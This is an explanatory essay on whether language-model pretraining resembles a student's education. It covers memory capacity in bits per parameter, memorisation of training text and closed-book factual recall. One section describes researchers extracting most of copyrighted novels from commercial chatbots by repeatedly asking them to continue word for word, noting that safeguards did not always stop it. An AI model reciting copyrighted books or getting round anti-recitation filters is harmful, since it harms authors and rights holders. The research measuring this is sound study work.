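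Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether education is associated with general ability (*g*) or with specific skills. They studied 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and gave them ten more tests at about age 70. The statistical model that fitted best linked education directly to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to a test of memory for short stories, but not to *g*. The three tests without a link, such as repeating digits backwards, all involve holding a sequence in mind.

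This is only suggestive. All the models fitted the data fairly well, and Judd and colleagues did find an effect on working memory in children. Three years after the Edinburgh study, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob thought too few researchers had measured *g* itself to settle the matter.

### Practice in one thing and improvement in another

Einstein told his audience in Albany that training the mind prepares a person for any mental work. By then psychologists had doubted this for decades. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments in which people practised a narrow task and then tried similar ones. In one, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess, until they became good at it. They improved less at estimating other areas, and generally did worst with unfamiliar shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one task helps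 with another only where the two share elements. For example, one participant had learned to correct for a tendency to guess too low, which helped with any shape.

Psychologists now distinguish near transfer, between closely related subjects, from far transfer, between subjects with little in common. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry and studying algebra to get better at Chinese. They reviewed meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music, chess and other activities that people have promoted as exercise for the mind. The meta-analyses covered nearly 22,000 participants in total.

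Training did produce near transfer. Far transfer at first appeared to be about 0.12 standard deviations, or less than two points on an IQ scale. But some of the studies had compared trained people with people who did nothing, so part of the gain could have come from the trained group's expectations. When Gobet and Sala counted only studies whose control groups did some other activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect fell to zero.

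A group of 48 researchers in the field had argued that kinds of training differ and should be judged separately. Gobet and Sala replied that the results varied no more between kinds of training than would be expected by chance. They had only three suitable samples for chess, but 27 for memory training in adults.

These results probably differ from the gains from schooling because school lasts for years and covers far more than a few weeks of memory exercises do. Students practise reading, arithmetic, vocabulary, drawing inferences from text and sitting still for a test, and many of these come up again in intelligence tests. In the studies of school entry dates, the gain was 6.2 points a year on tests of things that schools teach directly and 3.8 on other tests. Someone who has improved at a very large number of particular things will look generally more able, even if nothing transferred very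 far. This is still general ability, but it is not separate from what the person learned.

### Knowledge in expert performance

Chess is a good test of whether skill can be separated from knowledge, because strong players seem to succeed by reasoning alone. Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master could place 20 or more pieces. But when the experimenters scattered the same number of pieces at random, masters did no better than weaker players.

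So the masters did not have better memories in general. Chase and Simon proposed that a master recognises familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembers each group as a single item. Like anyone else, a master can hold only about five items in mind at once, but five chunks may contain most of the board. The usual estimate is about 50,000 chunks in a master's long-term memory. These chunks seem to be quite specific. Players remembered real positions less well when researchers mirrored them, though this did not change the relationships between the pieces.

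Later research has mostly supported the account, though it found that stronger players have a small advantage even on random boards. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the original experiments, in which a pause of more than two seconds between placing pieces marked the start of a new chunk. The results matched closely, though modern masters used much larger chunks than the master of 1973.

Chess players who remember a position still have to calculate to choose a good move. But their calculation starts from what they see in the position, and what a master sees depends on thousands of earlier positions.

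How well students understand a text depends partly on what they already know about its subject. In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie gave 64 American schoolchildren an account of half an inning of baseball and asked them to act it out with a model field, retell it and summarise it. Half of the good readers and half of the poor readers knew a lot about baseball. The poor readers who knew baseball did better than the good readers who didn't. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so a child who has never heard of a double play cannot follow a sentence about one, even if they can read it aloud fluently.

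Reading also takes a general skill. Both groups had to be able to decode the words, and that skill carries over to any text. But comprehension seems to depend heavily on facts about the subject, though teachers often treat it as a single general ability.

### Facts without memories of learning them

Amnesia is hard to explain if learning is one thing that either stays or fades. Developmental amnesia results from childhood damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to remember events. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with the condition, one injured at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. None of them could give a reliable account of their day. Yet all three attended mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

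These pupils kept facts and skills but forgot almost every lesson that taught them (the source, in the terms used earlier).

The neuroscientist Larry Squire and others objected that the three may still have had enough memory for events to learn facts in the usual way. Adults with similar damage often learn new facts very poorly. Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., lost much of the hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953. He could improve at tracing a star in a mirror from day to day without remembering that he had practised, but he learned very little new vocabulary. So it remains uncertain how far people can learn facts without any memory for events. Both sides agree that a person can know a fact without remembering learning it.

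The closest example of the opposite case, someone who has kept the ability but lost the facts, is a person with semantic dementia. People with this disease gradually lose the meanings of words and their general knowledge. Early on, many of them can still solve puzzles made of shapes and do arithmetic, and they often remember what they did last week. This is evidence that some kinds of reasoning survive without much factual knowledge. But these people spent decades learning facts before they fell ill, so their cases don't show that anyone could acquire the reasoning without the facts. They also struggle with anything that depends on knowing what words mean, which includes most of what schools teach.

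Former students forget the wording, the lessons themselves and much of what they never used again. They keep many of the facts they learned thoroughly or went on using, and they can often relearn the rest more quickly. Their ability to read, argue and solve problems also survives, partly because they still have those facts to work with. Real students therefore rarely fit the comparison, in which they forget the facts and keep the ability. If pretraining does resemble this kind of education, we should expect a pretrained model to know a great deal.

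## How much information the weights can hold

The second step of the student comparison is that a pretrained model's weights are far too small to contain its training text. This is true of any large model, but people usually argue it by comparing file sizes, which do not show how much information about the text training can store in the weights. Researchers have measured that amount directly, in bits per parameter.

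### Training on random strings

Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings to measure capacity separately from generalisation. Learning one random string doesn't help a model predict another, so it can predict only the strings it has memorised.

The measurement works like this:

1. A program generates a set of strings, picking every token at random from a fixed list in which all tokens are equally likely.
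2. The researchers train a new model on the set for a very long time, a million steps in this case.
3. They calculate how many bits the trained model has memorised about each string.
4. They repeat the process with larger and larger sets until the total stops rising.

For a string x of S tokens drawn from a list of V, the number of memorised bits is

m(x) = S log₂ V + log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole string, and a negative result counts as zero. With 64 tokens and a list of 2,048, each token carries 11 bits and the string carries 704. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1 in 2,048 and scores zero. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has memorised 640 of the 704 bits.

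The model memorises small sets of strings completely, so the total it retains at first grows in step with the data. The total then levels off at the model's capacity, and doubling the number of strings beyond that point roughly halves how much the model retains of each. Morris and colleagues tested models of the GPT-2 design with 100,000 to 20 million parameters and found that capacity grew in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. That is enough for each parameter to distinguish about 12 possibilities. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure.

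Each parameter takes up 16 or 32 bits on disk, but most of that space does not hold information about the training data. Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored 3.51 bits per parameter, and models trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83. Doubling the file size therefore increased its capacity by only 9%.

### Why other estimates differ

Earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, but for factual knowledge rather than random tokens. Two 2026 studies used random data, and their results are further apart.

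Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, reproduced the original figure on a model of 2.2 million parameters, getting 3.95 bits per parameter with 32-bit numbers. They also tested the trained models on 1,024 random strings that were not in the training data. The models scored less than a quarter of a bit on each, so the stored information was specific to the training strings. The result depended heavily on the length of training. The model held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.62 after 64,000, and the figure was still rising slowly at 256,000.

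Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only about 0.8. Their models were tiny, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and the task was different. Each example consisted of four random tokens and a random label, and only the label counted towards the score. They also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both make memorising harder. Song and Ye describe their figure as the storage their models achieved, not as an upper limit.

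The estimates of 0.8 and 3.6 do not contradict each other, because capacity in these experiments means how much a particular training procedure put into the weights. A better procedure might put in more, so 3.6 is strictly a lower bound on what the weights could hold. But it is probably well above what ordinary pretraining uses for memorising individual texts, because developers don't train models on random strings for a million steps.

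### What fits in 8 billion parameters

Morris and colleagues use the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training text, that is 0.0019 bits per token. Patel's figure of 0.07 bits, for a model with nearly nine times as many parameters, is what results from counting all 16 bits of every parameter. With 3.6 bits instead, the same model has room for about 0.017.

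(It is safer to count the training text in tokens than in bytes. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, which works out at less than half a byte per token, although a token of English usually covers about four characters.)

On average, then, the weights can hold almost nothing about each token, and the premise of the student comparison is right. But a model need not spread its capacity evenly. A model that has learned English well does not need 11 bits for each token of a novel, because it can already predict much of what comes next. If it needs 3 bits per token to store the exact text, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up 300,000 bits. That is about 0.001% of the model's 28.8 billion bits, which could hold about 96,000 such novels.

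| Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion parameters | Bits per training token | Novels that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | 6.3 billion bits | 0.0004 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 16 billion bits | 0.0011 | 53,000 |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 0.0019 | 96,000 |
| 3.95 | 31.6 billion bits | 0.0021 | 105,000 |

The choice of estimate changes the answer by a factor of five, and assuming 5 bits per token instead of 3 lowers it from 96,000 novels to 58,000. Under any of these assumptions, the model must lose nearly all of its training text but could still keep a large library. At 3 bits per token, it could keep about one token in every 1,560, or about half as many books as the Books3 collection contains.

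A model cannot use all of its capacity to store novels, because it needs some for the knowledge of English that makes 3 bits per token possible. That knowledge may not take up much space. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language's sounds, words and grammar. Its best estimate is 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it for the meanings of words, and its upper bound is about 41 million. Even the upper bound is less than 0.2% of 28.8 billion bits. A neural network may well store the same knowledge less compactly, but it would have to be hundreds of times less efficient to run out of room.

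A fact takes much less space to store than a novel. If each fact took 100 bits, which is generous for something like Winston Smith's place of work, the model could hold 288 million of them, so a lack of room wouldn't stop it from retaining facts.

### When the text no longer fits

The capacity figure also helps to explain when models start to generalise. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with short, deduplicated passages of real web text. With little data, the models memorised most of what they saw. As they added text, unintended memorisation rose until it approached the models' capacity, then fell as the models got better at predicting text in general. On the largest training sets, extraction worked no better on training text than on unseen text.

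Between these two phases, the models' error on unseen text rose as the amount of data approached their capacity, peaked when the two were about equal, and then fell. Researchers call this pattern double descent because error on unseen data often falls, rises to a peak and falls again as model size or training length increases.

Morris and colleagues suggest that this happens because, once a model can no longer store every example separately, it can only keep reducing its error by sharing information between examples, which means learning general patterns.

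Suppose, for illustration, that a model can store 1,000 bits and has to learn sums. Storing the answer to one sum takes 10 bits, and storing a procedure for adding any two numbers takes 500. With 20 sums to learn, memorising the answers takes less space than the procedure. Beyond 50 sums the procedure takes less space, but the model still has room to memorise up to 100 answers, which would not help it with any new sum. To get more than 100 sums right, it has to learn the procedure.

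Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation for why models generalise. Song and Ye trained small models on division in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a prime such as 113. They used half of all possible problems for training and the other half for testing. Many models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training half generalised straight away. Only larger ones memorised the answers first and learned to divide later, a delay known as grokking.

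Song and Ye explain this by the relative speed of memorising and learning the rule. Both get faster as models grow, but memorising speeds up more, so above a certain size it happens first. To test this, they measured how long models of each size took to memorise an equivalent amount of random data and how long they took to learn division. They used the size at which the two times were equal to predict where grokking would begin, and it typically began at a size about a third smaller. A model with room to memorise its training data may therefore still learn the general rule if that is quicker.

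The distinction hardly matters for a commercial model, because its training text exceeds its capacity more than a thousandfold. The model cannot memorise all of it, so the pressure to find general patterns is very strong. In this respect the comparison with a student seems sound.

### What models memorise anyway

Models go on memorising some passages after their capacity is full. Morris and colleagues examined a 20-million-parameter model trained on far more text than it could hold, and found that the passages it had memorised most strongly tended to contain rare words. One was a string of Japanese in an almost entirely English training set of about 260,000 passages, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. A plausible reason is that patterns learned from English don't help predict Japanese, so the passage kept producing large errors and training kept correcting them.

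Repetition makes memorising much more likely. Tan and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to an existing language model and trained it to answer questions about made-up personnel records. The training data included random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, which the model could reproduce only by memorising them. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

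This was additional training on a small dataset, and the numbers may differ in pretraining. But it shows why results from deduplicated text cannot settle what a commercial model remembers. Morris and colleagues removed the repetition that real training data contains. Their results are the best evidence on what happens to a passage that a model sees once among millions of others, but they don't cover a novel that thousands of web pages quote, so they are compatible with the memorisation of *1984*.

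The random-string models were also small, so applying their 3.6 bits per parameter to a model of 8 billion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 400. As a partial check, Tan and colleagues fitted adapters to two models with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. On their smallest model, an adapter on the layers that process each position separately stored one and a half times as much as an equally large adapter on the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. So 3.6 is an average for one kind of network and could be somewhat different for another.

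Pretraining may not fill a larger model's extra capacity with knowledge. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports diminishing returns from increasing both the data and the size of the model, and evidence of an upper bound on how much knowledge a model can retain from pretraining alone.

### Human memory in bits

The best-known measurement of human memory in bits is by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated in 1986 that a person's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. He based this on what people could show they remembered, without considering the brain's anatomy.

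*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the main method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory would help. To allow for lucky and intelligent guesses, he compared their scores with those of people who had not seen the material. He converted the difference into bits, divided by the study time, and got about two bits per second whatever the material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that would be 2.9 billion bits if people forgot nothing, which was precise enough because Landauer needed only the order of magnitude.

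He also estimated the total from how much people store about single items. According to Mollica and Piantadosi, he supposed that people store each picture they see as a random code. A longer code makes a new picture less likely to match an old one by chance, so he could estimate the code's length from how many mistakes people make in recognising pictures. This gave 10 to 14 bits per picture. A similar calculation for vocabulary gave 30 to 50 bits per word, and these calculations also led to a total of around a billion bits.

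By this reckoning, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for almost 30 times as much as a person remembers. Estimates based on the brain's physical structure instead give the brain more room than the model. Mollica and Piantadosi cite an estimate of 10 trillion bits, based on the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a research estimate of about a quadrillion bytes, which is 8 million times Landauer's figure.

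The numbers differ because they measure different things. Counting synapses is like counting all 16 bits of every parameter. Landauer's figure is closer to the amount a model retains from ordinary text. The random-string capacity, the most that researchers have managed to train into the weights, falls somewhere in between. Its nearest human equivalent would be Ebbinghaus learning nonsense syllables until his memory was full. Landauer himself distinguished retention from capacity in the title of his reply to a 1988 critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*. He called the reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

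Landauer's rate is more useful than his total for comparing a model with a student. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in between five and six tokens a second, so two bits per second is roughly 0.36 bits per token, nearly 200 times what the 8-billion-parameter model could keep on average. The rate is believable for a person. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the total flow of information through human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, so Landauer's readers would be keeping about a fifth of it. His rate probably overstates what they keep for life, since the tests came days later at most. Even so, a model has to discard far more of each page than a student does, and it retains more in total only because it reads so much.

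Landauer's estimate of a billion bits leaves out skills, such as Merkle's example of learning to ride a bicycle. A model's 28.8 billion bits have to cover everything it learns in pretraining, including any general ability.

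## How much training text models can recite

A model with 8 billion parameters has room for tens of thousands of novels, but it could in principle use all of that room for grammar, facts and skills. Google has said that training data does not stay in the model. Researchers test this by prompting models to reproduce training text. One long, exact passage is enough to disprove the claim that none of it stays, and they have found many. Establishing how much text models keep, and which text, is harder.

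### Early findings

In 2021 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training examples from a language model. The review *SoK* (2023) summarises later tests on the GPT-Neo models, in which larger models recited more training text. Models also recited text more often if it was repeated in the training data, and recited more of a passage's continuation when the prompt was longer. The effect of repetition is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of copies adds a similar amount of recitation.

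Removing duplicated text from the training data reduces memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on data without the duplicates.

These studies mostly report averages over random samples of training text, which cannot tell anyone whether a model holds a particular book.

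### Testing one book at a time

Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation of individual books in 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models included Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They picked 100 of the 200 books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including works by authors who were suing Meta and a mix of popular and obscure books.

Their program runs the probabilistic extraction test on the first 100 tokens of a book, using half of them as the prompt, then moves ten characters along and repeats the test until it reaches the end. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 tests. They overlap because outsiders don't know where a developer's software split the book for training, and a model may recite a passage from one starting point but not from another.

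A book's overall result is its coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one passage whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the model would produce each such passage at least about half the time, and at 1%, at least about once in a hundred attempts.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
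| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Llama 3.1 70B would need only about four attempts per passage to produce more than half of *1984*. The parts of the book's file that it had not memorised were mainly an editor's foreword and an appendix.

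Coincidence is a very unlikely explanation, because the researchers found only copyright notices and widely quoted passages when they ran the same test on Phi 4 or on four books published after the Llama models' training data ended.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. If that rate holds for all of Books3, it amounts to about 1,200 books' worth of text. A model could reach the same average by memorising six books in a thousand completely and nothing from the rest, or by memorising two pages of every 330-page book. The real pattern is closer to the first. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even at the lowest threshold of 0.1%, while *Harry Potter* had 96.3%.

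Size alone does not explain how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size. Newer Llama models had generally memorised more than older ones in the same size class. Cooper and colleagues expected popular books to be memorised more because other web pages repeat their text. This fits their finding that the seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations. But nobody fully understands why a model memorises one text and not another.

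Tests on 50-token passages give the model a fresh piece of the original each time, so a high score does not mean that it could write out the whole book. To see whether Llama 3.1 70B could, Cooper and colleagues gave it only the start of the first line of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program then fed the model its own output, keeping the most recent 3,000 tokens in the context window. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter number. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences were mostly in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". Apart from the opening words and chapter headings, all the text came from the model, so it must have been in the model's weights. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, not representative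 of most of the books they tested.

### Commercial systems

Companies usually train chatbots not to recite copyrighted text, and may add filters that block it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only matches of at least 100 words that were nearly exact and in the right order.

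Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the first request. Gemini eventually produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and Grok produced 70.3%. Gemini's longest near-exact passage was 9,070 words. Safeguards on the other systems did not always prevent recitation.

These figures are not typical. Ahmed and colleagues picked mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, and reported the best run for each. A filter also interrupted some early runs with Gemini, so an ordinary user might have seen much less. Even so, most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. They recovered nothing from any system for *The Duchess War* or for a control novel published in July 2025. The results are from 2025 systems and may not hold for newer ones.

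GPT-4.1 reproduced no qualifying passage of *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote a scene in which, as in the novel, a pale shape moves between the trees and a gaunt figure steps out of the shadows. Ahmed and colleagues found that all four systems produced text that was not in the book but shared its plot, themes and characters. They looked at only a small sample, but, as with *Sandman Slim*, it suggests that a model can keep the gist of a book without being able to recite it.

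### False alarms and near misses

Some reports of recitation are exaggerated. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after additional training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" could match a novel by chance. Researchers normally require about 37 words (50 tokens). The method also pools matches from 100 attempts at every passage, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, from which a good model could reconstruct some of the wording.

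The paper did not include the obvious check of running the same procedure on books the models had never seen. In 24 of its 243 tests, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper objects to the claim that the models recited most of a book, but does not dispute that they recited some text, since the longest exact passage was about 460 words.

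Exact matching can also miss text that most readers would say a model had recited. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example of a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing within five small edits. The coverage figures for open-weight models leave out such passages.

### How many copies it takes

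Outsiders rarely know how many copies of a book a commercial model was trained on, so several groups have trained their own models and controlled the number. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages. They mixed in 8,192-token passages from old books, including each between 1 and 128 times, with 500 different passages at each repetition level. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and looked for the longest error-free continuation.

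| Copies of each passage | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 | None | None | None |
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens (2 passages) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1 passage) | 500 tokens (4 passages) | 5,000 tokens (2 passages) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1 passage) | 7,000 tokens (1 passage) | 8,000 tokens (46 passages) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1 passage) | 7,000 tokens (3 passages) | 8,000 tokens (131 passages) |
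| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1 passage) | 8,000 tokens (3 passages) | 8,000 tokens (248 passages) |

The largest model recited almost nothing from passages it had seen 8 times, but it recited about 6,000 words without an error for half of the passages it had seen 128 times.

Earlier studies had found apparent cases of models reciting text they had seen only once in training. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined such cases by hand and concluded that most were illusions. More than half were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Others were slight variations on common texts, or followed a pattern such as a number sequence. When they inserted new passages just once into the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it could recite about 12 tokens of them at its peak, or about five if the words were in random order.

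Counting exact copies of a passage can also miss near-copies that a model learns from. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 passages that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete a substantial share of them. Many of the passages that the original model could complete were software licences, which circulate in slightly different versions, so the retrained model had probably learned the text from near-copies.

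The amount of other training data also matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages up to 256 times into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger collection memorised the passages less strongly. The Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many as the models in the table. If only relative frequency mattered, 128 copies in the table models' training data would correspond to about 23,000 in Llama 3's. That is probably too many, because bigger models need fewer copies. But the effect of collection size helps to explain why a commercial model might recite *Harry Potter* and hardly any of *Sandman Slim*.

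A book's popularity alone does not seem to make models much more likely to memorise it. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular old books equally often, their smaller model memorised both about equally well and their larger model memorised the popular ones only slightly better. Models probably memorise popular books better in practice because real training data contains more copies and quotations of them.

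If all the copies of a text came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. If they came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout training. A model can therefore forget a text it stops seeing, much as former students forget Spanish vocabulary they stop using.

Models keep traces of text before they can recite it. In one test, passages that had appeared four times were easier for the model to predict than unseen ones, but a difference in exact recitation emerged only for passages that had appeared 16 times. Ebbinghaus's savings scores similarly detected memories that could not be recalled.

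Xu and colleagues found that a model can keep a lot of information about text it cannot recite. They put 4,000 tokens of changing text in front of the repeated passages during training. Even after 128 copies, the largest model recited essentially none of the passages, but its uncertainty in predicting each token had fallen from the equivalent of 82 equally likely choices, for passages seen once, to fewer than four. The figure was about one for passages at the start of a training sequence, which the model recited almost perfectly.

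Traces in ordinary models appear to be much fainter. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up exactly how many times individual sentences from six classic novels occurred in the published training data of two model families, and measured how well the models predicted them. For sentences with 1 to 999 copies, the predictions hardly distinguished real sentences from altered ones, and the distinction was no clearer with more copies. It was much clearer for famous lines, most of which had around a thousand copies or more, but there were only twelve of them. The same lines were famous in both sets of training data, so the study could not separate the effect of repetition from whatever else makes a famous line easy to predict.

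This may not contradict the finding that a model can recite thousands of words after 32 copies, because Nik Khah's study measured the prediction of single sentences of 10 to 16 words, not the recitation of long passages from their opening words. The real collections were also bigger than the experimental ones, so each copy probably had less effect. The controlled experiments show what repetition can do under favourable conditions, and it would be a mistake to apply their thresholds directly to a commercial model.

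Developers can influence how much a model recites by changing how it sees the training text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared two matched models trained on the same repeated book excerpts. One saw the excerpts in the normal order. The other often had to predict a middle section from the text on either side, with the cuts in different places each time. The first recited more 32-token passages exactly (3,279 against 2,230), while the second more often recovered fragments.

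The Apertus developers went further and left some tokens out of the training score, so the models were never trained to predict every token in a sequence. *Apertus* (2025) reports that neither the 8-billion nor the 70-billion-parameter model recited any of the book passages inserted into its training data, even after 128 exposures. Recitation is therefore avoidable when pretraining a large model. But a model that can't recite a passage may still have learned a good deal from it, as the experiment with 4,000 tokens of changing text showed.

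### People who know a book by heart

Some people can recite whole books. Many Muslims learn the entire Quran, which is about as long as the first *Harry Potter* novel, usually through years of daily recitation followed by regular revision. The American actor John Basinger began learning Milton's *Paradise Lost* at 58 and took nine years and thousands of hours to memorise all 10,565 lines. Psychologists later tested him by giving him two lines and asking for the next ten, and he recalled most of the words. Researchers test language models in a similar way.

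Most students also memorise text, but on a smaller scale. They forget the wording of a textbook they read once, but can recite a prayer, a song or the multiplication tables decades later. Repetition has a similar effect on models. A person who spent about 50 hours reading a 6,000-word passage 128 times would probably know much of it by heart.

General ability helps both people and models to recite. Huang and colleagues found that models further into training, which predict text better, memorised longer passages after seeing the same number of copies. Models also usually memorised normal text better than the same words in random order, just as chess masters remember real positions better than random ones. Morris and colleagues found that models had memorised passages with rare words most strongly, but they measured memorisation in bits. Unfamiliar text takes more bits per token, so a model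 can store more information about it and still recite less.

The comparison with a student describes fairly well what happens to wording. A model loses the exact text of nearly everything that appears once in its training data, but keeps some of the text that appears many times. People normally learn a book by heart on purpose, whereas Llama 3.1 70B memorised *Harry Potter* as a by-product of learning to predict text.

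## How many facts models know and how they recall them

A model may know the facts on a page even if it cannot recite the page. This conflicts with the third step of the student comparison, which is that pretraining leaves a model with general ability but not facts. Researchers can test the third step with closed-book questions.

### Closed-book tests

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues gave language models sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". Google's BERT ranked the right word first for about a third of the facts in their largest test, though nobody had trained it to answer questions. Other researchers soon pointed out that a model could guess some answers, for example by assuming that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian.

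In 2020 Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer at Google trained the language model T5 to answer trivia questions with no text to consult, a task they called closed-book question answering. A version with 220 million parameters answered 29% of the questions in one trivia collection, and a version with 11 billion answered 50%. Extra training raised the larger version's score to about 60%.

Current models know far more. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a closed-book benchmark of difficult questions about law, health, business, science, software and the humanities. The paper that introduced it, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that most benchmarks encourage overconfidence because a model loses nothing by guessing. This one gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing if the model declines. The net score is

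100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so guessing pays only if the model has a better than even chance of being right.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | October 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

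The figures for the two older models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for Fable 5.2, the current leader, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some columns are calculated from the company's published rates. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's gain is probably larger than the table shows. When the benchmark came out a year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored just above zero.

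A higher share of right answers doesn't always mean more knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A low "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis calculates as the number of wrong answers as a share of all answers that were not right, doesn't always mean more knowledge either. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%, presumably because it declines most of what it doesn't know. In general, Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy rises strongly with size among models whose weights are public, as it did for T5.

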